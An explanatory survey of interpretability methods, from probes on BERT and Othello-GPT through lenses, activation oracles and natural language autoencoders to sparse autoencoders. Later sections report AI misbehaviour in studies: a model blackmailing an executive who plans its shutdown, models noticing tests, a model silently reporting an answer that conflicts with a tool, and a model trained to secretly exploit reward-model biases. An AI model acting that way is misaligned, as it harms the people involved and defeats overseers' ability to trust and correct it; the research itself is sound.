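Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result doesn't show that the model never needs them.

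The large drops in the first rows are less reliable. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 directions, which would damage almost anything the model does. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original procedure, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested. With their gentler method, targeted removal did more harm for all three, and BERT recovered when they put the correct labels back. BERT therefore seems to use grammar to predict words, but losing information about grammatical relations lowers its accuracy by about 15 points, not 87.

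### Othello-GPT

Probes are hard to test on language because nobody knows what a model ought to represent. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can recolour discs several squares away.

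Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, such as C5 or D6, and its task was to predict the next one. It had no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

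To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained model. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. These probes did badly on an untrained model, so they weren't working out the whole board by themselves. The researchers concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

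Next they picked a square, used gradient descent to adjust the model's activations until the probe reported a different disc there, and let the model continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and they worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach. This is much stronger evidence than the probe accuracy, because the model's predictions followed the edited board rather than the moves it had been given.

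### "Mine or yours"

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, noticed that some neurons in Othello-GPT fired on every other move. One fired on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when those colours were reversed. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he explains that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, because swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves the same.

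A little algebra shows why the linear probes failed. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, αm + βt + γ. This sum would have to be positive when m and t are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative when they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). But the sums for the first two cases add up to 2γ, and so do the sums for the last two, and 2γ can't be both positive and negative. This is the XOR problem again, which a probe with a hidden layer can solve. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes did this.

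Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". This raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% of squares to 99.6%. Edits also became simpler, because they could change a disc's owner by adding the "mine" direction to the activations. These edits left 0.10 errors on average.

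Garg's comparison with the input supports the new labels. A classifier given who placed each disc, but not which discs later changed colour, gets 80% of squares right with the old labels. The linear probe gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks the colour changes. With the new labels, the linear probe recovers 92% of the gap above the floor.

The first team's measurements were sound, but they drew the wrong conclusion about how the board was encoded because of their labels. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

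Later experiments suggest that the model may not always work out the whole board before choosing a move. Towards the end of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, although editing the model's representation of the board still changes the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version contains a linear board representation but doesn't use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer version does.

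Training data matters too. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work in which a version trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Their own probes on the random-game model can tell legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move breaks, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether the model uses the directions the probes found. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

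### Are concepts usually directions?

Othello-GPT became an important case for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In its simplest form,

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

where each v is the direction for one feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. If this is right, interpretation becomes much easier. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can measure how much each component contributed along a given direction. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace "empty" in Othello-GPT. The first layer's attention heads spread information about which squares have been played, and they write it in nearly the opposite direction to "empty".

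The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". More recent evidence comes from probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. Garg found that wording alone could explain the results on some sets of statements. But a single direction for truth would explain why probes trained on comparisons between numbers were also 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier trained on the wording did no better than chance.

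This evidence comes partly from researchers looking for linear codes. A linear probe can find only linearly readable information, and when it fails for one concept, researchers can always try another, as they did with Othello. The hypothesis is more convincing when someone uses it to predict a result. Nanda reports that before the linear representation in the Othello model was discovered, Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was working on top of one.

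The best-known exceptions are days of the week and months, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in circles inside several language models in 2024. We can place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

When the days of the week lie on a circle, moving two days forward is a rotation, and Sunday is next to Monday, which isn't possible if the days lie in order along a line. A linear probe could still name every day correctly by using one direction per day, so a researcher who saw only its accuracy might report seven separate features and miss the circle.

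Something similar may be true of Othello-GPT. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that the model's many linear directions, three for each square, can be rebuilt from a set of vectors for squares, a set for colours, and a matrix that combines them. The directions are real, but listing them separately leaves out how they are related.

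### Choosing the concepts before training

Concept bottleneck models avoid the search by giving a hidden layer its meanings in advance. The first part of the network turns an input x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), such as "has wings" or "has a curved beak". The second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training minimizes

L(y, f(ĉ)) + λ Σⱼ L(cⱼ, ĉⱼ)

where y is the correct answer, each c is a human label for one concept, and L measures the error. Unlike the digit network's hidden units, each concept unit has a target, so an activation of 0.9 for "has wings" can be wrong, and a user can correct it and see how the answer changes.

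This approach requires a lot of labelling. With 10,000 images and 100 concepts, people may have to supply a million concept labels in addition to the 10,000 answers. They also have to know in advance which concepts matter, so nobody could have included a unit for particle mass before physicists had the concept of mass.

Even with good labels, a unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a "has wings" unit outputs 0.80 for sparrows and 0.95 for eagles. Both count as "yes", so the unit makes no mistakes, but the next part of the network can use the difference to tell the two birds apart. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop it here, but would also discard any uncertainty about whether the bird has wings.

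Some newer designs give each concept a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) finds that these vectors vary between examples of the same concept and mix in details unrelated to it. For instance, the vector for "has wings" might also carry information about the sky behind the bird.

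## Can hidden states be translated into words?

Concept methods require researchers to choose a concept in advance, and with Othello-GPT they initially chose the wrong one. A language model already has tens of thousands of labels, since each of its output scores belongs to a known token. Several methods use these tokens, or whole sentences built from them, to describe states in the middle of the network.

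### Three lenses

A lens turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does this by treating the state h at some middle layer as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final rescaling step and its unembedding matrix U:

softmax(U norm(h))

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining blocks added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, tries this on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Lower layers give words like "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

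The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for the same words as the last layer does. This works fairly well near the output and badly further back. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a learned affine map (a matrix A and a constant vector b) for each layer:

softmax(U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible. But the best guess at the output may describe the current state poorly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step.

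Their own method, the Jacobian lens, asks what a small change to the state would make the model more likely to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, one for each pair of input and output numbers. They average it over a thousand prompts, all positions t in each prompt, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

softmax(U norm(Jh))

The averaging matters most. Suppose a layer represents "spider" with strength s, and later layers add s to the score for "spider" and s × q to the score for "eight", where q is 1 if the prompt is about legs and 0 otherwise. On a prompt about legs, both scores have a slope of 1 with respect to s, so the two words look equally good as descriptions. But if only one prompt in a thousand is about legs, the average slope for "eight" is 0.001, while the average for "spider" is still 1. On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* finds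 that "spiders" is the Jacobian lens's top word from layer 22 to layer 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replace it.

The Jacobian lens assumes that one linear map, averaged over ordinary text, adequately approximates everything the later layers do. It also describes a state only by what it disposes the model to say, so Barez and colleagues classify the lens under "computational dispositions". In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's word lists are mostly noise. These early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain something it could, which the lens fails to detect.

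### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Jacobian lens gives every token its own direction in a layer, which is the token's row of UJ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many different sums of these directions could produce the same state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25 with positive weights, and call the set of these sums the J-space. The J-space part of a layer's states typically accounts for less than 10% of their variation.

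To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swap a state's coordinates along two of them. For example, they change a state with coordinates of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" to 0.5 and 3, leaving the rest of the state alone. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

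The "ant" direction might partly encode "6", in which case the swap could change the answer to "6" without any reasoning about ants. But swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

The lens finds directions that affect the output, so a second experiment started with directions found without it. The researchers averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same concept, such as China, in different ways, then split the average into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

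Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model still continued the passage in good Spanish, even though it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

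A word in the readout need not represent a separate thought. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers interpret such clusters as one category expressed in many tokens. The swaps are also unreliable. Replacing one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 questions gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps usually failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as with number words.

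### The workspace claim and its critics

According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the human brain run unconsciously and in parallel, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared store of limited capacity that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, because the model can report its contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them for many purposes. For example, when the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared near the top of its readout. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

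Anthropic published three outside responses together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also note that recurrent loops sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. In addition, the theory predicts that content enters the workspace all at once or not at all. After Dehaene and Naccache raised this point, Anthropic's researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the network's state changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network, it settled near one country or the other.

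Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected workspace. The lens selects directions that have large effects on later outputs, so the finding that these directions influence many parts of the network could partly result from how the researchers chose them. They are also highly uncertain whether the model has subjective experience.

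In the third response, Neel Nanda, who found the "mine or yours" code in Othello-GPT, is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he calls the comparison with the brain the least interesting claim. His team tried to reproduce the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the multilingual results but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. This is consistent with a simpler explanation, that the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related.

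Nanda also questions an experiment on a blackmail test in which Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the scenario, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed a set of directions for such words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model seems to have behaved well partly because it recognized the test. But removing the direction for "test" also makes the model less likely to write "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda suspects the effect is real but finds its size hard to judge.

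The choice of vocabulary limits what any lens can find. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does this mean" at ambiguous lines, such as a line of verse with no title. When they steered the model away from these tokens while it read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognizing the pun. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, but a lens restricted to single English tokens could not express it.

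### Asking a model to describe the state

Sentences can express much more than single tokens, so other methods have a language model write the description. Patchscopes takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, at the position of a placeholder word in a prompt such as "Describe the following: X". The model continues the text, and researchers read the continuation as a description of the state. This needs no training, but the second run can add information that wasn't in the state. If the state represents France and the new prompt asks for a capital, the model can answer "Paris" even if the state didn't encode Paris.

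LatentQA trains a model for the job. Its training data pair activations from a conversation with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for example because they had told the original model to talk about quantum mechanics. Training minimizes

−log p(answer | question, h)

so the describing model learns to answer questions about the state h. Researchers call models of this kind activation oracles, and often train them first on a general task such as reproducing the text that led up to the activation.

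Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The question itself also gives the oracle a hint. For example, an oracle asked whether a state represents the user as Russian can guess the answer from the fact that someone asked.

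### Training a describer and a rebuilder together

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models, both copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description a few paragraphs long. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

If the copies start without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer state as input. So the researchers first cut passages of text off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They train the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The main training then repeats the following steps:

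1. The researchers run the original model on text, record a batch of activations from one layer, and scale each to length 1.
2. They insert an activation h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a special token's embedding, and the verbalizer writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z. A learned affine map turns its state at the last token into a rebuilt activation ĥ.
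4. They compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. They adjust the reconstructor by ordinary gradient descent to reduce the error. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so they train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low error more likely. A further penalty helps keep the text readable.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

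where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The preparation alone gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### Can false words give a good reconstruction?

The reconstruction error can be low even when the description is false. If we swapped the words "dog" and "cat" in everything the verbalizer writes, and changed the reconstructor to read each as the other, every ĥ would stay the same, and so would the error. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights likewise leaves a network's output unchanged. The words keep their usual meanings only because both models start out able to use English, Claude's lists give them examples of how to use it here, and the penalty discourages drift.

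Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one kind of private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change reduced the score only slightly, so the information isn't hidden in spelling or word order. This check can't rule out a code that swaps "dog" and "cat", though, because a translation would preserve the swap.

They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activation should hold. On five such tests, the autoencoders for three Claude models improved during training, though sometimes only a little. The one for Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. But the descriptions make many false claims about the text, at a roughly constant rate throughout training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims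 were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests the danger more directly, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally, and another after telling Claude to make every statement in its lists false. They then had Claude check the claims in the resulting descriptions against the original text.

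| | Usual lists | False lists |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after preparation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after preparation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuild activations almost equally well, although over 99% of what one of them writes is false. Training to reconstruct activations also made the normally prepared autoencoder less truthful, though it did remove useless material. When the researchers taught the verbalizer during preparation to end every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning.

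One explanation is that a little true information is enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, and an autoencoder prepared with only the final paragraph of each list, which is about that token, still scored 0.67. Another is that the false claims vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn, like the exchanged "dog" and "cat". Larger models seem to produce more truthful claims. By the same account, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to truthfulness even across models.

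All these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried changing descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour followed. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the real state:

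h′ = h + α‖h‖ (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

where α sets the strength. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the state outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced more odd answers than a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence than the couplet, because the edit doesn't insert the word the researchers want the model to say. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

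These edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model's behavior. They are weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because the difference between a "penalty" activation and a "reward" activation might steer the model the same way even if the state had never represented a reward.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" wasn't the trigger. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before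 the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned others.

This suggested that the model had learned to detect clues to a user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. They used the descriptions only to decide where to look, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting them. With an activation oracle, the researchers would have had to ask whether this user was Russian, which they probably wouldn't have thought to do.

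In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

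It is harder to confirm that a model suspects it is being tested, because there is no training file or correct sum to check against. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards thoughts of testing and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

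So the measure tracks something related to test awareness, but it can miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the model's own text, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

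A separate experiment shows that it can be hard to tell whether a description comes from the hidden state or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They had also taught it to exploit those biases secretly, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data, because the descriptions linked the odd recipes to "known reward model biases". But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model and had also learned the invented documents, so the link could have come from its training instead of the hidden state.

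An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. This difference between layers suggests that the activation affects the text. A more direct check would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never saw the documents, and see whether the text still mentions the biases or reward models.

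## Can hidden states be broken into parts with one meaning each?

Dictionary learning searches a large collection of hidden states for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each state is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. People try to work out what the directions stand for only afterwards, so they don't have to choose a concept in advance, as they do for a concept vector, and they aren't limited to words in the model's vocabulary, as they are with a lens. If the superposition hypothesis is right, and a layer stores many rarely active features in overlapping directions, a good dictionary would list each of those directions separately.

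An alternative is to train a model whose neurons each have one meaning from the start. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tried this by forcing neurons to be active rarely, but the neurons still responded to several things. To see why, suppose there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the network has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty, but in the other contexts it must split its probability among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model splits its probability between two tokens in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

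### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It has one hidden layer, usually with many more units than the state x has numbers. The encoder gives each unit an activation, and the decoder adds up the units' directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training minimizes the average of

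‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to exactly 0. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long to compensate. Papers call the SAE's units features or latents. "Latent" is safer because it doesn't imply that the unit stands for a property.

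The five arrows in the plane, W₁ to W₅, can serve as a tiny dictionary. Let c be 0, let the arrows be the decoder's directions, and let the encoder compute ReLU(1.447 Wᵢ · x − 0.447). For the state (0.9, 0.1), the five activations are

0.855, 0.093, 0, 0, 0

The decoder turns these back into (0.884, 0.088), with a squared error of about 0.0004 and an activity penalty of 0.948λ. The SAE thus represents the two numbers as a large amount of latent 1 and a small amount of latent 2. A real SAE has to learn both the arrows and the encoder during training.

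Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, and an SAE only approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a more powerful search might extract features that the model's own layers, which are about as simple as an SAE, could not use.

### Where the labels come from

Training doesn't label latents, so researchers label them much as they label neurons. A language model describes the passages on which a latent fires, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activations on new passages.

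A high average score for latents' labels can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE in which a few latents copy the whole state, while a very large number of others each fire on one particular pair of neighbouring tokens. Nearly every latent would get an excellent label, but the labels would explain almost nothing about the state. They therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

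Even an accurate label describes a unit that exists in the SAE, which stands in for the model, and not in the model itself. The labels also don't cover x − x̂, the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When researchers run the model with an SAE attached, they often add this remainder back to the rebuilt state so that the model behaves as before.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and tries to produce the block's output. Its error term is

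‖MLP(x) − x̂‖²

Unlike an SAE, which breaks up a state, a transcoder approximates a computation. One transcoder for GPT-2 uses 24,576 latents to approximate a block of 3,072 neurons. Each latent responds to one direction in the block's input and adds another to its output, so researchers can link latents across layers to build attribution graphs.

However, a transcoder and its MLP block can compute the same outputs in different ways, as the two XOR networks do, so the transcoder's labelled steps may not be the steps the model takes.

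### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent fired on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. In the blind rating, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, the median sample of a latent's activations scored 12.

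The dictionary also contained unexpected latents for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, and the larger dictionary had three. Of these three, one fired more on letters and another more on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they noticed that it fired when the encoded file was itself readable text.

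Replacing the MLP activations with rebuilt ones preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured by loss. With 131,072 latents, the figure rose to 94.5%.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model. It used dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt states explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

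The best-known latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

A republished version of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), includes a more informative test. One latent fired on functions that add numbers. When the researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and forced this latent on, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. The latent's label came from code on which it fires naturally, but the test activated it where it would normally be inactive, so the result is separate evidence that the label fits the way the model uses the latent's direction.

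The dictionaries did not cover every concept the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A concept had a roughly even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared in the training text about once every N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live latents for the same chance.

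### What a good reconstruction can hide

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic states built from known directions. Each state had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions. They trained four types of SAE on these states, each with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all for the most common features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to 0, recovered 43%.

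When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. Another type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. So SAEs can recover the directions, but the reconstruction score doesn't show whether they have.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on three common tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. In one version, the directions were not fully random, since training could move each one until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length could then come from training. But if the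 tests barely distinguish such an SAE from a fully trained one, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

This also helps explain why different random seeds produce different dictionaries. If directions can stay near their random starting points with little penalty, little pushes two runs toward the same ones. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites work showing that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained models. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other dictionary was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. Latents recurred more reliably than neurons, but this comparison can't separate differences between the models from differences between the dictionaries.

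### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which latents appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Researchers call this feature splitting. It is fairly harmless because the pieces are still easy to recognise, but we can't work out how many features the model has for a subject by counting its latents.

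Absorption is worse because it leaves hidden gaps in a latent that looks reliable. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in the model Gemma 2 2B that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short".

The penalty on activity can make a latent inactive on a word that has its property. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is the direction (0, 1). The word "short" has both properties, so its state is (1, 1), while the state of "sun" is (1, 0). With one latent per property, the SAE represents "short" with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent's direction is instead (0.707, 0.707), that latent alone can rebuild "short" with an activation of 1.414, for a penalty of only 1.414λ. Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, so the second has the lower training loss, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

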